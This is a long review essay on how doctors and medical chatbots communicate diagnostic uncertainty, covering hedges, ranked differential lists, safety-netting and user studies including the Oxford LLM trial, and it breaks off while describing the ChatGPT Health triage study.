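The similarity between those two doctors is weaker evidence, because the groups were small. With about 24 parents in each, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations and was less likely to detect a smaller one. A difference of that size would put the average parent in one group above roughly 82% of parents in the other. A list could therefore be moderately better or worse for trust than a single likely diagnosis.

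The study measured parents' impressions and intentions. Higher trust is not always better, because a parent who is very confident in the "most likely" diagnosis might be slower to bring the child back if the pain got worse.

*Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviews 19 studies, including a British survey by Ogden and colleagues of 66 GPs and 550 patients. The patients thought that hearing a doctor say things like "I don't know" would damage their confidence more than the GPs expected, but they saw little harm in a doctor looking something up in a book or on a computer.

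Epstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that American doctors who said "I don't know" did not get lower ratings. But the researchers recorded the doctors talking to actors and collected the ratings from the doctors' real patients, who had not heard those conversations. Gordon and colleagues studied 43 patients and found that openly expressed doubt was associated with greater satisfaction only when the doctor also gave information and treated the patient as a partner.

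Dahm and colleagues found no study of how leaving the uncertainty out affected patients' experience of care. Yet this is what many doctors do.

### What people prefer when they see both approaches

In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025), 111 UK adults each watched two videos of a doctor explaining either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor was open about the uncertainty and discussed other possible conditions in one video, and acknowledged no uncertainty in the other. The researchers randomised the order.

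Of the 111 viewers, 71 (64%) preferred the open doctor. The 95% confidence interval was 55% to 73%, so a majority of similar people would probably agree. Viewers also rated each doctor on scales from 0 to 10:

| Rating | Average change with the open doctor | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | +1.14 | 0.42 to 1.85 |
| Doctor's competence | +0.35 | −0.06 to 0.77 |
| Trust in the doctor | +0.17 | −0.30 to 0.65 |
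| Satisfaction | +0.21 | −0.35 to 0.78 |
| Wish for more tests | +0.31 | −0.70 to 1.31 |
| Likelihood of returning if symptoms persist or worsen | +0.31 | −0.23 to 0.84 |

Only the increase in worry was statistically significant. Openness probably reduced trust by less than a third of a point, if at all.

This seems to contradict the experiment with parents, in which "not sure" clearly reduced trust. But the open doctor in the video also explained the alternatives and the reasons for the tests, and many viewers said they liked having this extra information. Both results would make sense if "I'm not sure" harms trust when the doctor says nothing more, but does little harm when the doctor goes on to list the possibilities. Neither study tested this directly. A direct test would need another group of parents, whose doctor says "I'm not sure" and then lists the possible diseases.

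The video study may also overstate how much patients want openness. Viewers saw both doctors, so they could notice what the less open one left out, while a real patient hears only one explanation. The viewers were not typical patients either, since two-thirds were over 50 and three-quarters had degrees. However, preferences did not differ detectably by education or by how well people said they tolerated uncertainty.

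That makes it hard to guess which patients are in the minority that prefers less detail. Cox and colleagues conclude that doctors should ask patients what they want to know where possible, and otherwise err towards telling them more. They add that asking has limits, because a patient who doesn't know that scans can miss a bleed can't ask about it.

### Is the extra worry a reason to say less?

Doctors are right to expect some worry. In the video study, one viewer found the open version "scary", and another said that hearing about cancer would make them insist on tests they probably didn't need. American paediatric clinicians interviewed for *Pediatric clinician perspectives on communicating diagnostic uncertainty* (Meyer, Giardina and colleagues, 2019) also described parents reacting with fear and frustration when told that a diagnosis was uncertain.

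Patients can also worry when doctors don't mention possible causes. Some viewers said the less open doctor would have left them wondering whether anyone had checked for cancer. Young adults in Norway who had been diagnosed with cancer told Hauken and colleagues that doctors had not told them their suspicions. One went home, searched for the symptoms online and concluded, "It's worse not to know". In a Dutch study of 82 consultations, GPs' use of words like "maybe" and "probably" was not related to patients' anxiety.

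*In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (Cox and Fritz, 2025) argues that worry harms people only if it leaves them worse off overall. Worry that makes someone return to hospital when a headache gets worse may do more good than harm. Worry is harmful when it is out of proportion to the risk, interferes with daily life or concerns something the patient can do nothing about. Cox and Fritz think even harmful worry can be worth causing if the patient gains enough in understanding, trust and control over decisions. The GMC similarly asks doctors to anticipate distress and be considerate, but does not accept distress as a reason for silence.

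The argument depends partly on how many people return in time because of what the doctor told them. In the earlier headache example, 900 patients had a slower onset and 10 of them had a haemorrhage. Suppose that all 900 go home, and that 7 of the 10 would return in time if told only which symptoms to watch for. If the doctor also explained that those symptoms could mean a bleed, and 8 returned in time instead, the 890 patients without a haemorrhage would each have worried slightly more. Most people would probably accept that trade. But Cox and Fritz acknowledge that research has not yet shown whether talking about uncertainty makes patients more likely to return when they should.

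The video study cannot settle this because most viewers said they were very likely to return, whichever doctor they had watched. People's answers after a video may also differ from what they do when returning means taking a day off work and waiting for hours.

### Safety-netting, step by step

Safety-netting means telling a patient which changes should bring them back, how soon and to whom. The 2021 review by Cox and colleagues describes its main parts. For a patient going home with a probable migraine, a doctor could go through them like this:

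1. Explain that the diagnosis is provisional: "This is most likely a migraine, but I can't be certain."
2. Give the expected timescale: "It should be gone within three days."
3. Name the warning signs: "Watch for sudden severe pain, a fever with a stiff neck, confusion, or weakness in an arm or leg."
4. Explain where to go and how quickly: "If any of those happen, call an ambulance. If you still have the headache after three days, book an appointment with me."
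5. If the patient may need help to notice a change, give the same advice to a relative or carer.

Doctors often don't explain that a diagnosis is provisional. In the 2024 study's headache case, 77% of the hospital doctors told the patient when to return without mentioning that they might have missed something serious. Only one gave that possibility as the reason to return.

Patients can come to harm if they do not know that a diagnosis is provisional. Bhasale and colleagues analysed 142 diagnostic incidents reported by Australian GPs. In one, the GP suspected gastroenteritis, the patient did not realise that this was only a first guess, and appendicitis was diagnosed late. Poor communication with the patient about the need for further assessment was the main factor in only five incidents, though it may have contributed to others. British cancer patients diagnosed after an emergency visit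 told Black and colleagues that they had held firmly to an earlier, harmless explanation for their symptoms.

GPs generally agree that they should explain their doubts. In interviews with Tompson and colleagues, 25 GPs supported this but said that short appointments and patients who wanted "black and white answers" made it difficult.

### A leaflet for uncertain diagnoses

Khazen, Mirica and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty*, designed a one-page leaflet to help primary care doctors with this. The doctor dictates it in front of the patient, pausing for comments, and prints it at the end of the visit. It has six parts, shown here with an invented example for a patient with a cough and fever:

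| Part of the leaflet | Example |
|---|---|
| Most likely diagnosis and main alternatives | Probably a viral infection. Pneumonia is less likely. |
| What to monitor and what happens next | Check your temperature twice a day. If the fever continues, we will arrange a chest X-ray. |
| Expected improvement | The fever should go within three days. The cough may last three weeks. |
| Limits of the examination and tests | Your lungs sound clear, but I can't always hear early pneumonia. |
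| How to reach the doctor | Call the surgery if you aren't improving, or an ambulance if you struggle to breathe. |
| Space for the patient | Notes and questions |

An accompanying guide advises clinicians to take the patient's symptoms seriously, be open about uncertainty, agree on a concrete plan and avoid assuming they know what worries the patient.

The researchers revised the leaflet after interviews and focus groups. An early two-page version included a general explanation of diagnostic uncertainty. Patients found it too long, and some thought it read like a legal disclaimer. One said, "I want answers not excuses". The final version replaced most of the general explanation with details of the patient's own case and next steps.

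Two doctors tried the final leaflet with 15 patients, who all considered it an improvement. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because both doctors had helped design the leaflet and the trial had no comparison group. The researchers did not test whether patients remembered the alternatives or sought help sooner. They had also hoped the dictated text could serve as the doctor's notes, but could not find wording that suited both purposes.

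Hardeep Singh, senior author on the experiment with parents, called the work "a great start" in The Hospitalist. Singh noted that many of the patients who advised on the design came from advocacy groups and might not represent people with unclear diagnoses.

### What may not carry over to a chatbot

The doctors in these experiments expressed doubt at a later stage than most chatbots would. Test results were back in all the hospital cases, and the scan in the headache case was normal, so a doctor who mentioned a haemorrhage could add that the scan made it very unlikely. A chatbot replying to a first message has no scan to refer to and cannot examine the patient, so it may cause more worry than the doctor in the video did if it mentions a haemorrhage.

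Safety-netting also relies on a service the patient can return to. A surgery can phone with abnormal results or notice that someone has missed an appointment, but a chatbot that cannot send the first message cannot check on a user with a worsening headache who has stopped replying. The chatbot also has to replace "Come back and see me" with advice to contact someone else, who may know nothing about the conversation.

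Some of what helps patients accept doubt depends on the doctor's presence. Dahm and colleagues report that humour helped one patient accept uncertainty, and that patients were less likely to respond when a doctor looked away while giving the diagnosis. The parents in the American experiment only read about their doctor, which is closer to using a chatbot, but they were still judging a trained professional. Only experiments with AI answers can show whether readers also penalise software for a "not sure" answer.

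Other findings may transfer more easily to chatbots. Naming the alternatives, giving reasons and listing specific warning signs all work in writing, and a chatbot does not have to hurry because other patients are waiting. It could draft most of Khazen and colleagues' leaflet in seconds. However, where the leaflet covers the limits of the examination, the chatbot would have to write that nobody has examined the patient.

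## What users take from hedged answers and ranked lists

Readers can fail to identify the right condition even when a chatbot names it. In a randomised trial at Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how often this happens (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Other researchers have varied the wording or layout of AI answers to see how readers respond.

### The Oxford trial

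Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios and decided what they would do if the symptoms were their own. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage, and each participant worked through one or two. One scenario put the participant in the role of a 20-year-old student who suddenly got a terrible headache at the cinema.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 answers.

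Participants first chose one of five dispositions, or courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. They then named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right disposition for each. Four other doctors wrote differentials without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers merged their lists. A participant passed by naming any condition on the merged list. This standard is lenient because someone with the headache scenario could pass by naming only cluster headache, which is very painful but not life-threatening.

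| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model. If a third of the model users' answers had included one, for example, about 47% of the control group's would have. The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

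Participants in all four groups chose the right disposition about equally often, in 43% of cases overall, and tended to underestimate how urgent the symptoms were. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, and were much better at naming a relevant condition than at recommending what to do about it.

### Where the right condition got lost

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases. In conversations with participants, they named one in about 69, and fewer than 35 participants included one in their final answer. The models therefore named a relevant condition in about 26 fewer cases during conversations, and participants left out a relevant condition the models had named in at least 34.

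Missing information explains much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 participants had left out important details in their first message. Only seven of them added more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. In two transcripts, the model focused almost entirely on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia.

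In two of the headache conversations, participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency because the messages were so similar. But only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, the detail that made haemorrhage the most likely diagnosis in the invented example. GPT-4o was right to take this into account, but it was wrong to reassure the first participant without asking about onset. A severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention however it starts, because it could be meningitis.

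### How well people chose among the model's suggestions

The second loss has more to do with how people read a list. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant, meaning they were on the doctors' list. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were relevant. If they had picked at random from the model's suggestions, about 34% would have been relevant, so their own judgement added less than five percentage points.

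The researchers did not deduct marks for wrong conditions, so participants would have scored better by copying down every condition the model mentioned. They would then have passed whenever a relevant condition came up, which was in about 69% of conversations. Instead, they shortened the list and often dropped the relevant ones. This resembles premature closure, but by the reader.

The question may have encouraged participants to narrow the list. They had to name the conditions relevant to their decision, and someone who had chosen an ambulance because of a possible haemorrhage had little reason to add migraine. The researchers' example, "suspected broken bone", also contained only one condition.

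Bean and colleagues randomised which model people used, not how it presented its answer, so the trial cannot show whether a ranked list would have helped. One participant may have seen a numbered list, while another saw a single suggestion or several spread over many messages. Comparing these conversations afterwards would not answer the question, because a model may well offer more conditions when a case is vague, and vague cases are harder whatever the format.

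A few participants apparently relied on the model's tone. When the researchers asked people to justify their choices, one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Tone is a poor guide to choosing from a list if the model sounds equally confident about every item.

### Why simulated patients miss the problem

Several of the tests described earlier used a language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, using GPT-4o in place of the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right disposition in 57.3%, considerably better than real people did. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard, and for relevant conditions the two sets of scores were unrelated.

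Simulated patients probably give fuller descriptions and remember more of the reply than real users do, so a developer who tested a chatbot only on them would overestimate how much it helps real users.

The three models are old, and newer ones are much better at diagnosis. A model that asked better questions could reduce the first loss, but more medical knowledge alone would not reduce the second, which arose after the model had named a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users. Their participants were also imagining the symptoms, and people who are actually ill may read more carefully or may be too frightened to do so.

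### Adding "I'm not sure"

The simplest way to vary an answer is to add a hedge. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. Participants could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

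One group saw plain AI answers. For the second group, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For the third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group saw no AI answers.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
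| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

The first-person hedge significantly reduced agreement and confidence and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge had similar but smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without the AI did best, because the AI was wrong half the time. Compared with them, people who saw plain answers did better when the AI was right (88.5% against 77.9%) and much worse when it was wrong (33.0% against 64.7%).

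A hedge can also put people off a correct answer. In the first-person group, hedging lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If w is the chance that a hedged answer is wrong, the hedge gains 8.4 × w points of accuracy and costs 3.0 × (1 − w). The two are equal when

w = 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4) ≈ 26%

On these figures, a first-person hedge helps when the answer has more than about a 25% chance of being wrong. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is 43%. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, using the first-person hedge on every answer would lower its readers' accuracy by about two percentage points. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that hedges are useful mainly when the model can identify which of its answers are doubtful. This experiment added hedges to right and wrong answers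 at random.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that occasional hedges made people more careful with every answer. People in the first-person group answered 73.6% of questions correctly even when the answer they saw had no hedge, about ten points more than the group that never saw a hedge.

Hedges also affected whether people checked answers. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. But this group was less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for plain answers. Readers seem to penalise software for the phrase "I'm not sure", as the parents in the earlier experiment penalised a doctor, though hedging barely changed readers' ratings of the system's trustworthiness.

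Kim and colleagues also asked participants why the AI expressed uncertainty. Most who had seen hedges thought it could not answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful. People who read a hedge as a legal precaution have little reason to check the answer.

These results are hard to extend to diagnosis because they come from yes-or-no questions, where someone who doubts one answer knows what the alternative is. Someone who is told "It seems like a migraine" and doubts it doesn't know whether the alternative is a tension headache or a brain haemorrhage.

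### Percentages, diagrams and coloured words

More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave eight hard yes-or-no medical questions to 192 people in the US who had university degrees and no medical job. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw one percentage for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument. The fourth saw each word shaded by how uncertain the model was about it.

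| What the display showed | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One percentage | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A percentage for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate. Shaded words made people about six points more likely to agree with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the extra agreement did not help. Shading based on word probabilities does not show whether an answer is true.

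The diagram made people check less. They clicked on a source for 31.8% of questions and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% in the group with no uncertainty information. The paper's text and table give different figures for some measures of checking, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without other sources. One participant explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". But people who saw the diagram judged the answer no more accurately than other participants, and they were less confident in their own answers.

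Like that diagram, a list of conditions with a percentage beside each one looks thorough, and a reader might feel that somebody has already done the checking. The experiment did not test such a list, but it shows that people can respond to a detailed account of uncertainty by investigating less.

The numbers may also have been poor. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the model's uncertainty estimates as they were, even if they were overconfident. Better numbers might have helped people more, so the experiment cannot establish whether the problem was the numbers or how they were displayed.

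### Telling readers what to check

Another approach is to direct readers to the doubtful parts of an answer. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for long AI-written texts. The system lists doubtful claims in order of priority, describes how each might be wrong and suggests how to check it. For example, it can point out that a sentence may have confused two locations.

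Eighteen students used both U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The texts covered subjects such as astronomy and people's lives, not medicine. With each display, the students had five chances to check a claim before passing the text to an imaginary teammate.

| Result | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on claims that contained no error, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
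| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Correct judgements about the checked claims | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. U-Lens clearly helped people find what to check, but it may or may not have helped them reach the right conclusion. It differed from the labels in several ways, so the result does not show whether the ranking, the explanations or the suggested actions were responsible.

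However, six of the 18 participants worried that the system broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. Readers of a medical answer might therefore pay less attention to a warning sign that the system failed to mark than they would if nothing were marked.

The comparison is still relevant to chatbots because the sentence labels resemble generic hedges, while U-Lens's explanations resemble specific ones, such as "This depends on how fast the pain came on". A patient can often recall this kind of detail, which is easier than checking a claim about astronomy.

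### When an app names one diagnosis

Readers can be very willing to accept a single answer. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (2022), Kopka reports an experiment with 494 people in the US, none of them medical professionals. They read about a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes and decided whether he should see a professional or look after it himself. A mock symptom checker, an app that suggests a diagnosis and a course of action, then contradicted their decision.

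The app named psoriasis and recommended seeing a professional if a participant had chosen self-care, and named athlete's foot and recommended self-care if the participant had chosen professional care. Athlete's foot was the right diagnosis, so the app misled participants who had started with the right answer and corrected the others.

Of the 494 participants, 384 (77.7%) changed their decision to match the app, whichever decision it supported. Among the 34 who had been completely certain of their first decision, 19 changed it. A picture of a doctor or an AI icon made no detectable difference.

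Kopka's participants followed the app far more readily than the Oxford participants adopted the models' suggestions. The tasks were too different to show that readers take in one clear diagnosis better than several. Kopka's participants had two options and saw the recommended one on a single screen, while the Oxford participants had to remember and name conditions after a conversation. Kopka had also picked this case because people were about evenly split over it, and neither choice was dangerous. People might resist more if the advice were to ignore chest pain.

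The experiment shows why it is not enough for an answer to influence readers. A format that makes people adopt whatever comes first will help them when the model is right and mislead them when it is wrong. Kopka did not test a version that named both psoriasis and athlete's foot, so it is unclear whether naming a second condition would have made participants more cautious.

### Reading order as likelihood

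Readers may also interpret the order of a ranked list differently than its author intended. In *Experiences with Web Search on Medical Concerns and Self Diagnosis*, White and Horvitz (2009) surveyed 515 Microsoft employees who searched the web for medical information. They asked how often respondents assumed that search results for a symptom listed more likely illnesses first. Of the respondents, 115 (22%) said they never did, 14 said they always did, and the rest said they sometimes did, if only rarely.

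Search engines do not rank pages by how likely each condition is. White and Horvitz note that a search for a common symptom can bring up alarming pages, partly because so much of the web is about serious illness and partly because ranking may depend on what earlier users clicked. Pages about brain tumours, for example, may rank higher if frightened people click on them.

People who always treated a result's rank as a sign of how likely the condition was reported more anxiety about undiagnosed conditions than those who never did, averaging 3.3 and 2.2 out of 10. The difference is weak evidence because the first group had only 14 people, and anxious people may read the results differently. The sample was also unusual, since all the respondents worked for a technology company and only about a tenth of the employees invited took part.

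A doctor may put a dangerous condition first on a differential even when it is unlikely. In the headache example, a doctor who has not yet asked about onset might write "haemorrhage" first as a reminder to exclude it. A patient who assumes the list is ordered by likelihood will think haemorrhage is the most probable explanation, although its probability at that stage is 5%.

The survey also suggests that the other conditions mentioned alongside a serious one can affect how frightening it is. The main reasons people gave for becoming anxious included the mention of serious conditions (64%) and the absence of harmless ones (36%). About half of all respondents said that searching had at some point made them less anxious, and one explained that further reading had shown that the serious illness was unlikely. A list that names the harmless causes and explains the order could provide that context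 immediately, but White and Horvitz surveyed people about search engines, and chatbot users may read lists differently.

### What clinicians do with several probabilities

Better evidence on ranked probabilities comes from clinicians, who already know what the conditions are. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl and Rinner, 2020) reports an experiment with 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. They chose from seven possible diagnoses for photographs of skin lesions, first alone and then with help from an image classifier, which is a different kind of AI from a chatbot.

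In a study that compared several kinds of help with diagnosing lesions, clinicians' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw a probability for each of seven possible diagnoses. It did not improve when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or when they saw similar images with known diagnoses.

This comparison does not show that several diagnoses are better than one, because the alternative was a probability of malignancy, not a single diagnosis. A dermatologist cannot tell from an 84% chance of cancer which of three cancers or precancerous conditions it is. Tschandl and Rinner make a similar point and suggest that the probability may still be useful for deciding whether to take a biopsy. A fairer comparison would have shown some clinicians only the classifier's top diagnosis.

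When clinicians changed their minds, they almost always switched to the top-ranked diagnosis, so a single answer might have produced much of the gain. But when they disagreed with the classifier and kept their own diagnosis, the classifier had usually ranked it second or third. The lower places on the list apparently worked as a second opinion on the clinician's own diagnosis. Clinicians were also more likely to switch when the gap between the top diagnosis and their own was large, so the numbers mattered as well as the order.

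Wrong lists also misled clinicians. The researchers altered some of the probabilities so that a random incorrect diagnosis came first. Clinicians' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with the normal list and fell by 6.3 with the altered one. This happened at every level of experience.

The least experienced clinicians benefited most and changed their first diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the most experienced. The experts gained about 13 points when they had been unsure and nothing when they had been confident, although there were only 15 of them. Even an inexperienced clinician can look at a lesion and judge whether the second diagnosis on a list fits it. The Oxford participants had no such knowledge and did little better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions. If the trend among clinicians extended to lay people, they would change their minds even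 more often, but not necessarily for the better.

### Lists built to contain the right answer

A prediction set is a list that a program makes just long enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The usual method, called conformal prediction, works in three steps:

1. Take past cases with known diagnoses, for example 99 of them, and record the probability that the model gave to the true condition in each.
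2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest. The 90th becomes the cut-off.
3. For each new patient, list every condition to which the model gives at least that probability.

If the new patients are like the past ones, the list will contain the true condition at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the method sets the cut-off from the actual outcomes of past cases. A poor model produces longer lists. List length therefore indicates how hard a case was for the model, with one condition for an easy case and six for a hard one.

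Suppose the cut-off for listing a condition in the headache example is 20%. For a patient whose pain peaked within a minute, the probabilities are 40% for haemorrhage, 35% for migraine and 25% for another benign cause, so all three appear. If nobody has asked about onset, the probabilities are 5% for haemorrhage, 70% for migraine and 25% for the other benign cause, so haemorrhage is left off the list.

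That omission is compatible with the promised 90%. Among 1,000 patients whose onset is unknown, a list of migraine and another benign cause contains the right answer for 950. It is wrong for the other 50, who all have a haemorrhage. The guarantee applies on average across all patients, not to each disease separately, so a list that is right 95% of the time can miss every case of a dangerous condition. One remedy is to set a separate, lower cut-off for dangerous conditions, which makes the lists longer.

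A patient might also misread the guarantee that "this list is right 90% of the time" as meaning that the first condition has a 90% chance of being the cause, or that all the conditions are equally likely. A prediction set doesn't rank the conditions it contains, although a chatbot could add a ranking.

### A trial of hedges against lists

None of these experiments compared patients given a hedged sentence with patients given a ranked list of diagnoses. Bean and colleagues did not control the format, and Kim and colleagues used questions with no list of possible answers. Tschandl and Rinner tested ranked probabilities, but on clinicians.

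A suitable trial would separate two things that usually come together, admitting doubt and naming alternatives. That takes four versions of each answer:

| | One condition | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | "This is a migraine." | "Most likely a migraine, then another harmless headache. A brain haemorrhage is unlikely but dangerous." |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems like a migraine." | "I'm not sure, but it's most likely a migraine, then another harmless headache. A brain haemorrhage is unlikely but dangerous." |

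Every version should end with the same advice about when to get help, or the advice could cause any difference in the results. Participants should read fixed answers, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, because in a live conversation the model would write something different to each person.

The trial needs cases where the first condition listed is right, where a lower one is right, and where the right condition is missing. Without the last two kinds, a format could score well just by making people trust the top of the list. The trial also needs both harmless and dangerous cases. If every case were an emergency, such as a haemorrhage, a format that led everyone to go to hospital would score well.

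Researchers should use what people choose to do as the main outcome. They should also ask how likely people think each condition is, how worried they are, and which conditions they can still name a few days later. Recall matters because listing haemorrhage does little good if the reader has forgotten it by the time the headache gets worse.

Such a trial would have to be large. If about half of all answers are right, a trial with 600 answers per group, like the one at Oxford, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points between two formats. Detecting an overall difference of five points between lists and single conditions would take about 3,100 independent answers across the four groups. Detecting whether the effect of a hedge changes by five points when alternatives follow it would take about four times as many.

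The better format would then need a second trial with live conversations. A list can help only if it includes the right condition, and about a quarter of the Oxford cases had already gone wrong by that point because the model lacked the facts or misread them.

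## What an answer should contain, and what developers and regulators ask

Nobody has run such a trial yet, so developers have to choose the form of a chatbot's answers on partial evidence.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose a user writes, "I've had a terrible headache since this morning. What is it?" The message doesn't mention how quickly the pain came on. Here are three invented replies, starting with a confident diagnosis:

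> This is a migraine. Rest in a dark room, drink some water and take a painkiller. It should pass within a day.

The second is a hedged answer:

> I'm not sure, but it may be a migraine. Headaches have many causes, so please see a doctor if you're concerned.

The third is a short ranked list:

> Call an ambulance now if the pain reached its worst within about a minute, or if you have a fever with a stiff neck, confusion, or weakness in an arm or leg. Otherwise, the main possibilities, from most to least likely, are migraine (especially if you've had headaches like this before), another harmless headache such as a tension headache, and bleeding in the brain, which is unlikely but dangerous. I can't rule out bleeding because nobody has examined you. For now, rest and take paracetamol as the packet directs. If the headache hasn't eased by tomorrow, see a doctor. If any of the signs above appears,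 call an ambulance.

If the user has a migraine, the first reply is correct and the quickest to read. If the user has a haemorrhage, they stay at home after the first reply, and after the second they must decide whether they are worried enough to see a doctor. Using the invented figures from earlier, the third reply's opening question would lead 100 of 1,000 such users to call an ambulance, including 40 of the 50 who have a haemorrhage, while the other 10 would have to rely on the warning signs.

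The warning signs here are only an illustration, and clinicians would need to check and extend them before a chatbot used this text.

### How well evidence supports each part

| Part of the third reply | Relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest causes | Parents trusted a doctor who named a disease more than one who was only "not sure" | Some support, but from a small study of doctors |
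| Dangerous condition | Most viewers preferred a doctor who discussed other conditions, though it worried them more | Some support, also from doctors |
| Question that separates the causes | In 16 of 30 Oxford transcripts, the first message lacked important details | Good evidence of the need, none that users answer such a question reliably |
| What to do now | Oxford participants tended to underestimate urgency | Clearly needed, but the wording is a guess |
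| What should change the plan | Safety-netting is established medical practice | Reasonable guess, since its effect on when people return is unclear |
| Stating that the order means likelihood | Many people sometimes read search results as if likelier illnesses came first | Reasonable guess from an old survey |

Putting the emergency advice first is also a guess, which assumes that some readers stop after two lines. The number of conditions to list is a guess too. A longer list would catch more diseases, but the Oxford participants already dropped many of the conditions that models gave them.

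The third reply leaves out a confidence rating because a "high confidence" label would make a wrong answer more convincing. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence when judging how urgently someone needed care. The models chose "high" for 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 cases in which they underestimated an emergency.

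### Why the action should not follow the top condition

The third reply ranks migraine first but opens with advice about an ambulance. The ranking depends only on each condition's probability, but the right action also depends on how much harm a delay would do.

Two patients can even have the same ranked list and need different care. The table uses the earlier values of 19 units of benefit for a timely scan and 1 unit of harm for a needless one:

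| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 50% | 74% |
| Another benign cause | 30% | 25% |
| Brain haemorrhage | 20% | 1% |
| Expected gain from a scan | 0.20 × 19 = 3.80 | 0.01 × 19 = 0.19 |
| Expected loss from a scan | 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 |
| Better choice | Scan | No scan |

A chatbot that based its advice only on the most likely condition would tell both patients to rest. It would be right about which diagnosis was most likely in both cases, but its advice would be dangerous for the first patient.

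Basing the recommended action on the leading diagnosis would also make the advice unstable, since models often change that diagnosis merely because a patient disagrees.

### The ChatGPT Health study

A chatbot can also recognise the danger and still recommend the wrong action. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues found an example in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. Their evaluation, the first independent one of the tool, appeared in *Nature Medicine* that February.

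According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the researchers wrote 60 scenarios covering 21 specialties. Three physicians decided how urgent each one was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then ran each scenario under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and obstacles such as a lack of insurance. This gave 960 responses. The tool had to choose one of four levels of care:

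- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to an emergency department now

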